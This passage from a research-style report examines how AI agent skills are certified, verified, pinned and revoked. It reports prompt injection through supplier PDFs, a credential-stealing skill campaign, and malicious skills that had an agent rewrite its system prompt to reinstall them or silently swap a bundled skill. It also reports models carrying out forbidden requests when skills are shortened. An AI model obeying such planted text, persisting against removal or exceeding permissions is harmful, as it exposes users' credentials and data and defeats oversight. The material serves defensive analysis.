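Metere combines the methods in one theorem. If the static analysis, the type check and the search all succeed for a skill, and the runtime runs its audit check every time it empties the buffer, the skill is contained in every session the runtime admits.

The type check keeps undeclared calls by the model from reaching anything outside the runtime, and the static analysis rules out undeclared effects by the scripts. Everything in the trace comes from the model or from a script, so if both parts lie within D, the whole trace does too. Containment therefore depends on these two methods and not on the search, which bears only on whether the log is accurate.

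The theorem holds under several assumptions, some of them large:

- The analyser never underestimates a script.
- No route to the outside world avoids the dispatch function.
- The runtime's code does what its design specifies. Metere assumes this, and notes that his own runtime has no proof of it.
- The tools that produce and recheck the evidence are free of relevant errors.

He also lists gaps that remain even then. The model can disclose private information in an ordinary message to the user, which involves no capability. Someone else can change a file after an action is approved but before it runs. And a person can be tricked or pressured into approving something harmful. The paper's abstract mentions only one gap, the model's freedom to refuse to act, which isn't on this list. Side channels, such as information leaked through the timing of calls, are also out of scope.

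### Three places where the argument fails

The theorem conflicts with the definition of containment. Metere's trace explicitly includes every call the model requests, even those the runtime denies. Suppose a line in a supplier's PDF gets the model to request a payment, and the runtime refuses. The runtime has worked as intended, but the trace now contains `pay`, which isn't in D, so the skill has broken containment. Nothing in the invoice skill could prevent this, because the model may request anything. On a literal reading, no skill with a limited manifest could be proved contained. The theorem would hold only if "every session that the runtime admits" left out all sessions with a refused call, but that would exclude the sessions in which somebody attacked.

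Containment should apply only to the effects that took place, and refused requests should stay in the log as a warning sign. With this fix, the argument from the type check and the static analysis holds.

A harder problem is that containment ignores the targets of actions, which the audit check compares. Metere claims that any contained session passes the audit check, provided that the log correctly records every effect and the gate always gives the same answer to the same call. But suppose the manifest allows deletions, the bookkeeper approves deleting a draft, and a faulty runtime deletes the payroll file instead. The session is contained because only a declared kind of action occurred. The audit check still fails, because the log records the deletion of a draft but the folder is missing its payroll file.

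The proof avoids this case through its assumption that the log is correct. If the log accurately records what happened, with no false entries, then it matches the observed changes already, and containment adds nothing. The two properties are in fact independent, and all four combinations can occur:

| | Audit check passes | Audit check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Contained** | Approved deletion of the draft, correctly logged | Payroll file deleted, draft recorded |
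| **Not contained** | Undeclared deletion that the bookkeeper approved, correctly logged | Undeclared deletion that nobody logged |

Because containment omits targets, it also has the weakness of Wu and colleagues' vocabulary, which doesn't distinguish the accountant from a thief. Metere's manifests and static analysis do name targets, so the definition could require every executed pair of capability and target to match a manifest entry. Even this stronger version wouldn't imply the audit check, because a runtime could mix up two declared targets.

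The remaining problem is Metere's claim that an adversarial model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call. The argument is that the gate turns each request into one of |D| declared capabilities or a refusal, and a choice among |D| + 1 possibilities can carry no more information than that. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, guarantees that later processing can't add any. For the invoice skill the limit would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per call, too little to reveal a single digit.

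The bound is correct for the choice of capability, but it doesn't limit how much the content of the call can leak. For `publish`, the runtime sends the accountant an email whose body the model wrote. A thousand characters of plain text, each chosen from the 95 printable ones, can carry 1,000 × log₂ 95, or about 6,600 bits, and an attached spreadsheet can carry far more. Metere suggests that summarising the arguments could push leakage below the bound, but the arguments are the reason leakage exceeds it.

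A runtime could set a real limit by restricting the email's content. If it fixed the recipient and the wording and let the model fill in only a total between 0.00 and 999,999.99, the email could take 100 million forms and carry at most about 26.6 bits of information. The model could still send a false total, so a firm that pays based on that figure needs somebody to check it.

These errors affect how much an operator should rely on the scheme. Metere lists the harmful effects of prompt injection among the attacks his methods block. A repaired version would stop the injected payment and the email to a stranger, but not a false bank account number in the spreadsheet. A proof also doesn't give a skill more freedom in his scheme, since the runtime treats FORMAL just like TESTED. He expects most skills to stay at TESTED and only those that can make payments, change a database's structure or start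 programs to be proved.

The evidence that the methods work in practice is one worked example and 53 unit tests (small automatic tests of the software). Metere does not say how many published skills would pass.

### SkillFortify's lattice and its theorems

SkillFortify, the analyser that also computes a trust score, has a larger test behind it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes a vocabulary of eight resources: the file system, the network, environment variables, the command shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each one, a skill has one of four levels of access:

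NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more than". A skill's capabilities are a list of eight levels, one for each resource. There are four possible levels, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible lists. One list is no more than another if it is no higher on any resource. This ordering is a lattice, so any two lists have a smallest list that covers both. The analyser uses that smallest list to combine what it finds in different parts of a skill.

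The analyser searches a skill for features that imply types of access. A web address implies READ on the network, a request that submits data implies WRITE, and a shell command implies WRITE on the shell. The analyser combines these into an inferred list, I, and compares it with the declared list, D. If I ⊑ D, it reports no violation.

The soundness theorem states that if the analyser reports no violation, no execution of the skill accesses any resource above its declared level. The skill's actual access never exceeds the inferred level I, because the inference overestimates, and I does not exceed the declared level D, because the check passed. A companion theorem on confinement states that no operation in the skill's code needs more than the declared level. This follows almost directly, since I is defined as the combination of all those operations. The paper also gives a theorem for a sandbox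 that would check each action as it happens, but the sandbox is a design that the current version does not include.

The weakest part of the proof is the assumption that the inference overestimates what a skill can do. A shell command can read files, delete them or open a connection, yet the analyser records only WRITE on the shell. If the invoice skill declared access to the shell and the file system, then ran a program that sent the invoices out but contained no web address in its text, the analyser would detect nothing beyond the declaration. Metere's method is stricter because it treats an unanalysed program as capable of anything.

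The paper limits the guarantee to the operations that the analyser extracts from the skill. The analyser doesn't extract a command that a script assembles from fragments while running, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The guarantee also excludes the model's choices. If SKILL.md tells the agent to email the spreadsheet, that instruction contains no web address or command, so the published rules would infer no network access.

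The vocabulary can't specify targets either, so reading one folder and reading the whole disk both count as READ on the file system. The check also runs only when a skill declares its capabilities, which few published skills do.

| | Metere's methods | SkillFortify |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Nine kinds, with targets | Eight resources at four levels, no targets |
| Starting an unanalysed program | Counts as any effect | Counts as WRITE on the shell |
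| Undeclared calls by the model | The runtime blocks them | Not covered |
| Released analyser | Text patterns | Text patterns |
| Evidence | One worked example, 53 unit tests | 540 generated skills |

SkillFortify also uses its capability lists to decide which versions of skills can be installed. It turns the choice into a logical formula, with one true-or-false variable for each version of each skill, and forbids any version that needs more than the operator's policy allows. The formula has a solution exactly when a permitted set of versions exists. This check is more reliable than the analysis of behaviour because it depends only on entries in a table. It is only as accurate as those entries, so a skill whose list understates the capabilities it needs would pass.

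### Why a sound analyser missed 20 malicious skills

The benchmark contains 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, all generated by a program. SkillFortify's precision was 100%, so every skill it flagged was malicious, and its F1 score, which combines precision with recall, was 96.15%. The recall follows from these two numbers. With precision at 1,

recall = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.9615 / 1.0385 ≈ 0.926.

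That is 250 of the 270 malicious skills, with 20 missed. An analyser with a soundness theorem can miss malicious skills because the theorem is about exceeding a declaration, and a skill can be malicious without doing that. The list of misses makes this clearer:

| Attack | Missed | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | 8 | 8 |
| Typosquatting | 4 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 24 |
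| Theft of data over the web | 2 | 30 |
| Theft of data through domain-name lookups | 1 | 18 |
| Theft of credentials | 1 | 30 |
| Disguised code | 1 | 26 |
| The other six types | 0 | 126 |

In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a skill under the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's software fetches the wrong package. In typosquatting, the attacker uses a name that closely resembles a popular skill's. These 12 misses are compatible with soundness, because the deception is in the name, and analyzing the contents would not reveal it without a list of genuine names for comparison.

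The other eight are more troubling. Five involve stealing data or hiding code, which a containment check should detect if the skill hasn't declared the access. Of the 20 misses, 14 were in configuration files for MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through a common protocol). The paper says these files give the analyser very little text to work with. It argues that these cases don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover operations the analyser failed to extract.

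That defence is logically sound but of little use to an operator. A clean report is a guarantee only if the analyser extracted everything, and the report doesn't show whether it did. A better design would have the analyser return "unknown" when it finds text it can't interpret, as Metere's would with code it can't summarise.

The benchmark doesn't test the theorem. SkillFortify counts a skill as malicious if it raises at least one finding of medium severity or higher, and matching against a catalogue of known attack patterns was enough for all 250 detections. The catalogue and the malicious specimens draw on the same published incidents and studies, so a high score is unsurprising. The harmless skills are also artificial, which explains the perfect precision. A sound analyser would normally produce false alarms, because it overestimates on purpose. The paper acknowledges this, though an older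 passage still credits the theorem with the absence of false alarms. No other scanner was run on the same skills.

The most informative result is that SkillFortify's information-flow rule caught no malicious skills that its pattern catalogue had missed. The rule looks for a skill that both encodes data and contacts an outside address, a combination typical of theft. The developer expected it to catch attacks too spread out for any single pattern to detect. It fired 44 times on the malicious skills, but the catalogue had already flagged the skill each time, so the number of malicious skills detected would have been 250 with or without the rule.

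Tracking information flow could still be useful. Each malicious skill in the benchmark contains a single attack, and every skill that triggered the rule also matched a pattern directly. The developer says that a fair test would need attacks split into steps that each look harmless, and that he didn't build one. The rule is also a crude version of the idea, since it checks whether two features appear in the same skill, not whether the private data reaches the outside address.

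### Scripts that are easier to prove

Much of the difficulty comes from letting scripts act directly on the computer. The invoice skill could avoid this if the runtime read the PDFs, extracted their text and passed it to `total.py`, which would do nothing but return a number. The runtime would then write the spreadsheet through its buffer and send the email through its gate.

The script would need no capabilities of its own, so an analyser would only have to establish that it has no effects. If the analyser were wrong, a sandbox without file or network access could enforce the same limit. All other actions would pass through the runtime, which can check each target against the manifest. The firm would still have to trust the runtime's PDF reader, which has to process files from strangers. But one reader could serve every skill that handles PDFs, so examiners would not have to repeat their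 work on it for each new package.

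## When does a certificate stop being true?

A certificate, even one backed by a proof, describes one version of a skill on the day an examiner signed it. Afterwards the skill's files may change, and so may the websites, the model and the other skills it works with. A runtime can detect a change to the files by comparing hashes. The other changes leave the skill's folder unchanged, so the certificate still looks valid.

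### Clean skills that turn malicious

In July 2026 an attacker got users to install skills from skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, before changing them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day. On July 2 the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organisation with names almost identical to those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's whole public repository, including its genuine skills. By July 5 the copied skills were collecting installs on skills.sh. Their files still matched the originals, so an examiner who read them that day would have correctly found nothing wrong.

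On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide in seven places. The guide presented downloading and running code from the attacker's server as part of the supported way to install Paperclip. That code searched 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine for passwords and access keys and sent what it found to the attacker. That day the leading skill reached eighth place on the registry's trending list, and the six skills in the family had 46,600 installs in total.

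By August 2 the family's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller, because the registry counts installs instead of people, and the total combines the installs of several skills that refer to one another.

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious. One likely reason is that the harmful text was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip, while the main skill files described ordinary tasks. Some skills in the family only directed the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred to the guide.

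The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells agent security and used the findings to promote its own tool. However, archived pages and the repository's change history support the dates.

### What version pinning covers

Version pinning means recording the hash of the exact files an examiner read and refusing to load any others. A firm that had pinned the July 5 version of a Paperclip skill would have kept the clean files on July 11, while a firm that accepted whatever the registry listed under that name would have received the new ones.

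A pin covers only the files that went into the hash. On July 6, five days before the skills changed, the attacker put malicious code elsewhere in the same repository. This would not have changed a hash of a skill's folder, but anyone who ran the software from that repository could have triggered the code. Similarly, if a pinned skill sends the agent to a second skill by name, the second skill may have changed without affecting the pin. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reported a June demonstration that material outside a reviewed package can change after the review.

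Pinning also blocks fixes. If somebody finds a security hole in the PDF library that the invoice skill uses, the pinned skill keeps the hole until an examiner certifies a new version. A firm could instead accept each update after a week's delay, so that others have time to find any problem. The delay would have protected the firm from the two Python packages but not from the skills, which were still on the registry three weeks later.

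### The world around the skill changes

If one of the firm's suppliers moves the total to a different column on its bills, `total.py` will add up the wrong numbers even though nobody has changed the script. Badhe and colleagues call this environment drift. They warn that a saved procedure for using a web service fails silently when the service changes its addresses or the kinds of data it accepts, unless something checks the interface automatically.

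*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, distinguishes three kinds of website drift. The site's navigation or page structure may change, so a skill starts from the wrong place. The labels and positions a skill uses to find a button may change even though the button is still there. Or a pop-up may block the skill partway through.

*SKILL.nb* (2026) measured how real software updates affect saved skills. It moved 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9. Agents attempted the tasks either from a fresh start or with procedures they had saved on version 15. With two existing methods for saving procedures, agents did worse on the new versions when they used the old procedures than when they started fresh, so an outdated skill may be worse than no skill. The paper's own method avoided this loss, though nobody else has repeated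 the comparison.

An examiner can prepare for drift by listing a skill's assumptions about its surroundings. The invoice skill, for example, depends on each bill having a column headed "Total" in dollars. SkillGuard, the tool in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), extracts such assumptions from a skill and checks only those. General probes that ignored these assumptions raised false alarms in 40% of cases. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, so its false-alarm rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. When it searched for drift in live services, 86% of its alarms were correct by a conservative count.

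Knowing which assumption had failed also made repair easier. One round succeeded 78% of the time with that information and 10% without it. These are the developers' own figures. A method that raises few false alarms can also still miss many changes.

Unbrowse, a skill marketplace described in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026), rechecks its skills every six hours. A program on each agent's computer calls the web interfaces that the skills use and checks whether the replies still have the documented structure. If a field has disappeared or changed type, the program flags the interface for re-verification. The marketplace hides skills with confirmed failures from search results until somebody verifies them again.

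This check calls only interfaces that read data, because those are safe to call, so it doesn't test the ones a skill uses to post or make payments. It also compares structure but not meaning, so it would miss a price that switches from dollars to euros, because the value is still a number.

Drift mostly undermines claims about reliability, since a redesigned bill doesn't give the skill any new capability. But drift can also change who a declared target refers to. If the accountant leaves her job and her employer gives her email address to a successor, the invoice skill still sends mail only to the declared address, but the firm's records now go to someone the firm never approved.

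### The model changes

A firm can switch to a different model without changing the skill. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) measured the effect of such a switch in simulation, using twelve skills for actions such as unlocking a door, streaming from a camera or setting a thermostat. Each skill contained rules about who may request the action and under what conditions. The researchers made 108 requests that broke those rules, such as asking for a camera stream when a resident had not consented.

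With identical skills, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 carried out none of the forbidden requests. Of the models run locally, a small version of Qwen 3.8 carried out 2 and Gemma 4 carried out 36. An examiner who tested only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have certified all twelve skills, but if a firm had then run them on Gemma 4 to save money, the model would have carried out a third of the forbidden requests.

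Even the scores of zero are weaker than they look. The 108 requests consist of three forbidden variants for each skill, with three repetitions, and the researchers treat the skill as the unit of evidence. If none of twelve skills fails, the share of similar skills that would fail could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%.

The skills' usefulness also depended on the model. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34 of 36 permitted tasks, up from 28, while Gemma 4 completed 33, down from 36.

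Some claims on a certificate stay true when the model changes. A signature still identifies the signer, an analysis of `total.py` still holds, and a gate still refuses undeclared calls. But anything the examiner learned by running the skill with the old model needs to be tested again. A runtime could compare the model in use with the one on the certificate and ask for approval again when they differ. This requires an exact version identifier, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its public name.

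### Two certified skills can leak data together

Suppose the firm installs a second skill, which writes a monthly update for the firm's public web page. An examiner has certified that each skill stays within these limits:

| Skill | Reads from | Sends to |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice skill | Supplier bills | The accountant |
| Posting skill | A folder of drafts | The public page |

The firm wants supplier data to go only to the accountant, and each skill, run alone, follows that rule. The posting skill never opens a bill. But when both skills run in one session, they share the model's context window. The agent totals October's bills in the morning, and the suppliers' names and amounts are still there when the bookkeeper asks for the monthly update that afternoon. The posting skill's instructions call for a mention of what the team has been working on, so the agent writes that the firm has just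 paid a named supplier 40,000 dollars.

The gate allows the post because the posting skill's manifest lists that page. The audit check also passes because the log and the page both show one post. This leak can happen without an attacker, although a supplier could also provoke it with a hidden line in a PDF.

In general, a skill that can read from a set of sources S and send to a set of destinations T can cause any flow in S × T. Two skills in one session can cause any flow in

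(S₁ ∪ S₂) × (T₁ ∪ T₂).

That adds S₁ × T₂ and S₂ × T₁ to the flows the skills could produce separately, and here S₁ × T₂ is the leak. If a firm has twenty skills, each with one source and one destination, the 20 certified flows become 400 possible ones.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a rule that forbids combining file reading with outbound network access. A skill that only reads files passes, and so does a skill that only uses the network, but the two together fail. The fix is to apply the rule to the whole set of installed skills.

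How often such combinations cause harm depends on the model. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) paired skills that find things with skills that act on what was found, such as one that identifies a target and one that changes it. Attacks never succeeded with the finding skill alone and succeeded 1.4% of the time with the acting skill alone. With both, they succeeded 33.6% or 35.9% of the time, depending on the version of the test. The rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4, while Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more resistant.

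In a control experiment in *When Safe Skills Collide*, however, the model complied with the harmful request most often, 17 times out of 18, when it had no skills. The paper concludes that a combination of skills makes the harm possible, but the model's disposition determines whether it happens. The other study's result probably differs because its acting skills needed targets that only its finding skills supplied. Whatever the reason, an examiner can't attribute a leak to a pair of skills without also testing the model alone.

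Combinations of skills are hard to check in advance because there are so many. The 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues catalogued form about 2.3 billion pairs. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) narrows the search by linking two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input. Simpler methods that match skills by risk labels or data types mostly produced chains that no agent could carry out.

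The method yielded 612 risky chains, a provisional count because a language model confirmed them. In 84 of the chains (13.7%), Cisco's scanner had rated every skill safe. The other 528 each included at least one skill without a safe rating, so checking skills individually would have given some warning in most cases.

A firm's own runtime is in a better position than a certifier, because it knows which skills the firm has installed. Twenty skills make only 190 pairs. The runtime could also track the data itself, and Metere's classification labels suggest how. A label has a sensitivity rank ℓ, a set of subject areas C and a set R that limits who may receive the material. When the agent combines two pieces of material with labels a and b, the result gets the label

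a ⊔ b = ⟨max(ℓₐ, ℓ_b), Cₐ ∪ C_b, Rₐ ∩ R_b⟩.

If the bills may go only to the accountant and the drafts may go to anybody, anything made from both may go only to the accountant. A runtime that enforced the label would refuse the post. Metere calls this rule correct but blunt. Once the agent had read a bill, it couldn't publish even a holiday notice in that session, because the runtime has no way to check whether the notice draws on the bill. He lists a provable way to relax the label as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the firm can run the two skills in separate sessions.

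### The agent edits its own skills

Some agents write new skills or improve old ones as they work, and every edit produces a version nobody has certified. Metere's rule requires approval for any edit and fresh verification before the next session, even if the edit is made indirectly, such as by a script that writes to the skill's folder. The log records both approved and refused attempts.

If an agent improved one skill every day, checking each edit by hand would take 7.5 to 15 hours a month, at the 15 to 30 minutes per skill that Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers needed. An automatic check takes less human time, but its errors accumulate. If one edit in fifty introduces a fault that the check misses, a skill has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of having no such faults after thirty edits.

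*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, 103 of them from 2026. Reported failures include poorer retrieval as a library grows, checks that become less dependable (verification drift), libraries that grow without becoming more useful (skill inflation), and a collapse in performance when maintenance stops. In one benchmark, agents could use their saved skills often but gain little from them. Li also finds that benchmarks still provide too little information about safety and how a library develops, since many report only the final score.

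The survey lists ten operations that change a library, and they affect certificates differently. Refining or rewriting a skill changes its hash, so a runtime can detect the change. Merging two certified skills creates a third that has no certificate. Reranking changes the order in which the agent finds skills, so the agent may pick a different skill for the same request even though no skill file has changed. Certificates for individual skills can't reflect this, so an operator would also have to version the library as a whole.

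Text other than skills also directs an agent. According to The Next Web, Zenity found one malicious skill that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives in every session, so that the agent would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another uninstalled a skill that comes with Claude and replaced it with an imitation without telling the user. Metere's rule would catch the replacement, because it changes a loaded skill. To catch the rewritten system prompt, the runtime would also have to protect the agent's standing instructions.

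### Deleting a line that seems redundant

Developers shorten skills when a newer model no longer needs the explanations, because shorter instructions are faster and cheaper. They usually delete a line, run some test tasks, and keep the deletion if the agent still succeeds. Zhan and colleagues show why this is dangerous, using a skill that streams video from a living-room camera. The skill explains how to operate the camera and requires the consent of every affected resident. If all the test tasks involve residents who have consented, deleting the consent rule doesn't change the results.

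The argument applies to any condition. Suppose a skill allows an action only if a condition c holds, and c holds in every test. A version of the skill without the condition can then give identical results in every test but behave completely differently when c fails. However many of these tests succeed, they can't show that the condition is redundant. For example, an invoice skill might say not to send the summary while a bill is in dispute. If no bill is disputed in any of the test months, that instruction will look unnecessary.

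The researchers automated this kind of pruning for their twelve skills and four models, which gave 48 shortened versions. The procedure removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of the clauses, and 31 versions had nothing left. All 48 still met the target on permitted tasks. The researchers then made the forbidden requests, 108 for each model, and counted how many went through:

| Model | Full skill | Shortened skill | Shortened, conditions put back in the text | Shortened, conditions enforced by the runtime |
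|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

After shortening, all twelve skills let at least one forbidden action through. The total number let through rose from 38 to 265 out of 432.

Zhan and colleagues propose a certificate for deletions with two requirements. If U is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes and E is the number of forbidden actions that go through, the shortened skill S′ has to satisfy

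U(S′) ≥ U(S) − 10 percentage points and E(S′) = 0

for every model that will run it. To measure E, a tester takes a permitted request and changes exactly one fact, such as a resident's consent, while keeping the action the same. The requirements stay separate so that a high completion rate can't compensate for a forbidden action.

Moving the conditions into the runtime brought E to zero for all four models, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed the other requirement. It completed 27 of 36 permitted tasks, down from 34 with the full skill. The runtime refused none of them. The losses came before its check, mostly because the model declined to propose the action. A version that combined a short statement of responsibilities in the text with the runtime check passed for every model, but it would have failed if GPT-5.6 Sol had refused once more.

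A variant with stricter matching failed for two models, partly because the runtime refused permitted requests when a model had filled in an optional setting that the permission didn't mention. A certificate that lists exact parameters could block legitimate calls in the same way.

The zeros apply only to the requests tested, and they hold only if every action passes through the runtime's check. The only physical device the researchers tested was a read-only camera. With both models tested, requests without valid authority reached the camera under the shortened skill, but the runtime version stopped them.

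### Why a revocation notice is not enough

When an examiner learns that a certificate no longer holds, she has to revoke it, or withdraw it before its expiry date. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the revocation of agents' permissions to use tools into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a notice |
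| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing and has confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

An acknowledgment at C2 does not guarantee that a revocation has reached the gateways, though an issuer may assume it does. The researchers set up eight gateways and two receivers, each passing notices to four gateways, then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, but the notices never reached its four gateways, and 112 of 225 test calls took effect after the revocation. When the researchers restored the link, no test calls did.

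The count was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines because the design routed exactly 112 calls through the uninformed gateways. The experiment therefore shows that a stored notice can coexist with live permissions, but not how often this happens in practice.

A monitor that checks only stages C0 to C3 cannot detect the problem, because those stages look the same whether or not the gateways received the notice. Liu, Yu and Zhang count a revocation as complete only when C0 holds, every known gateway has reached C4, and independent records of files and databases confirm C5. Even then, the finding covers only the known gateways and the period observed.

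They also tested an agent that chose its own next steps. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice had only reached storage, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases.

A skill's certificate would pass through similar stages, from the examiner to a registry, the firm's computer and then the runtime. But cancelling the skill's permissions at runtime doesn't remove its instructions from the model's context window, so the safest course is to end the session.

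To tell runtimes that a certificate has been revoked, Metere suggests borrowing from the certificates that secure websites, which rely on published revocation lists, online status checks and short lifetimes. Short lifetimes work even if the runtime is never told. If a certificate lasts 91 days and the examiner revokes it at a random moment, a firm that doesn't hear about it keeps trusting the skill for another 45 days on average. A one-day certificate cuts that to half a day, but the invoice run stops if the issuer's server is down that morning. For a skill that runs once a month, it would be simpler for the runtime to check the certificate's status with the issuer just before each run and not start without an answer.

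Removing a skill from a registry doesn't revoke existing copies. Vercel and GitHub took down the Paperclip imitations within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but the instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines, where people have to delete them by hand. Revocation also can't recover what a skill has stolen. If users can't rule out that the malware ran, Zenity Labs advises them to replace every password and key it could have reached.

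### A certified skill in an uncertified agent

A skill's certificate, even at Metere's FORMAL level, doesn't cover what an agent does without using any skill. In many products, a session includes a command shell and general file tools that aren't part of any skill or listed in any skill's manifest.

A model may use its tools in ways nobody authorised. In the control experiment of *When Safe Skills Collide*, which had no skills installed, the model complied with a harmful request almost every time. If the firm ran its invoice skill on a model like that, the skill's certificate could remain entirely true while the agent opened the payroll folder with a file tool that the skill never uses.

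## Who certifies skills, and who is liable when one does harm?

A useful certifier needs to understand the skill, have a reason to judge it honestly, and be accountable for its mistakes. Nobody who rates skills today clearly meets all three conditions. Most labels come from the companies that publish or list the skills, and registries commonly disclaim responsibility in their terms of use.

### Five possible certifiers

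The invoice skill could get its certificate from any of five parties:

| Certifier | What it knows | Why it might certify too easily |
|---|---|---|
| The author | The skill's purpose and design | He wants people to install it |
| The registry | Other uploads, user reports, every version | A large catalogue attracts users |
| The vendor of the runtime | How its product loads and confines skills | More skills make the product more useful |
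| The operator, here the firm | Its own files, suppliers and accountant | It wants the work done and may lack the expertise |
| An independent auditor | Attacks on many other skills | The author may be paying her |

A skill's author knows it best, including anything he has hidden in it. A registry can notice that one account has uploaded hundreds of similar packages, but it can't afford to have people read every skill. Only the firm using the skill knows whether its payroll folder is stored beside its invoices, but its control ends at its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, funded by the Australian government: as a company's agents start to deal with other organisations, more of the necessary controls lie outside the company's control.

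Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare three certifiers for agents that act inside a person's online accounts. The platform that hosts the account knows its own systems and fraud patterns, but could use safety as an excuse to shut out rivals. A government agency has legal authority but may update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents it would judge, and accept the platform's own review for low-risk uses. A skill registry has a different conflict of interest, because it gains from admitting skills.

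### What today's labels attest

NVIDIA runs one of the most developed certification schemes, but only for skills it publishes for its own software. It calls a skill "verified" once it has catalogued the skill, scanned it with SkillSpector, signed it and attached a skill card. The card is a machine-readable file that lists the skill's owner, licence, dependencies and known risks.

The signature shows that the files have not changed since they were signed, and the scan means that NVIDIA's own scanner found nothing that led the company to withhold the skill. The card is NVIDIA's description of its own product. NVIDIA initially postponed standard measurements of task performance but now publishes some.

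NVIDIA signs every file in the published folder, but its sample command for checking the signature includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which, as its name suggests, accepts extra, unsigned files. Python normally looks for modules in a script's own folder first, so an attacker could run his own code by putting a file called `csv.py` beside a signed script that uses Python's standard `csv` module. A stricter check would reject any folder that contains an unsigned file.

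ClawHub rates skills that strangers upload, using the automated scans described earlier. OpenClaw says the registry blocks malicious skills and can drop those with a suspicious or hidden status from public search. The absence of a warning means only that a skill has passed the scanners.

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* also forbids publishers from misleading users about a skill's security, inflating its install count or hiding its need for secret keys. ClawHub can hide a listing, block installs or ban the publisher, but these rules offer victims no compensation. OpenClaw's *Security* directs people to report honest mistakes in a skill to the publisher or the source repository instead of through ClawHub's reporting channel. The author of a careless script may therefore be the only person who judges how serious the flaw is.

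Neither the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nor OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, appears to certify skills. The draft *Agent Trust Protocol*, a format for signed certificates about agents, is labeled "NIST CAISI Submission" (CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The label indicates that somebody submitted the draft, not that NIST adopted it. NVIDIA bases the coverage of its scanner, SkillSpector, partly on OWASP's guidance, but that doesn't mean OWASP has examined the scanner or any skill.

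### AGTP-TRUST rates agents

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), known as AGTP-TRUST, proposes a rating system for agents that communicate through a protocol called AGTP. Hood posted it as an individual submission with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but it has no formal standing as a standard. Hood calls it an early working draft, and the October 2026 version expires on 3 May 2027.

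AGTP-TRUST has three tiers of identity, and the numbering runs in the opposite direction to that of Jiang and colleagues, whose Tier 1 is the most restricted:

| Tier | Evidence of identity | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Verified | Control of a web domain, an entry in a public log, or a domain plus a blockchain signature | Eligible for everything, including payments |
| 2, Org-Asserted | A claim to belong to an organisation, without proof | Mostly read-only queries, with a visible warning |
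| 3, Experimental | None | Development and testing only |

A separate trust score between 0 and 1 rates the agent's behaviour. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. In Hood's example, a Tier 1 agent with a score of 0.30 has a certain identity but a poor record. The organisation that issues the score chooses the formula and may keep it secret, although Hood recommends publishing the method.

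The identity check would not have stopped the Paperclip campaign. The attacker registered a domain that closely resembled a real company's, and because he controlled it, he could have passed the domain check for Tier 1. The rating also covers the whole agent, so a newly installed skill would inherit it, as on the Cloud Security Alliance's ladder.

The June version recommends limits on the age of a score, from 24 hours for reading to 30 seconds for payments. It also recommends that issuers refresh the scores of agents that handle transactions at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshed a score only that often, the score would be fresh enough for payments for 30 of every 300 seconds, or about one payment in ten. The June version also requires Tier 1 agents to use a package format called `.nomo`. Hood's company is called Nomotic, so he may have a commercial interest in the scheme.

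### Signed credentials for skills and agents

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies signed credentials to individual skills. A skill's distributor signs a statement that a particular agent holds the skill. The statement includes that agent's cryptographic identifier, so another agent couldn't copy it and use it as its own.

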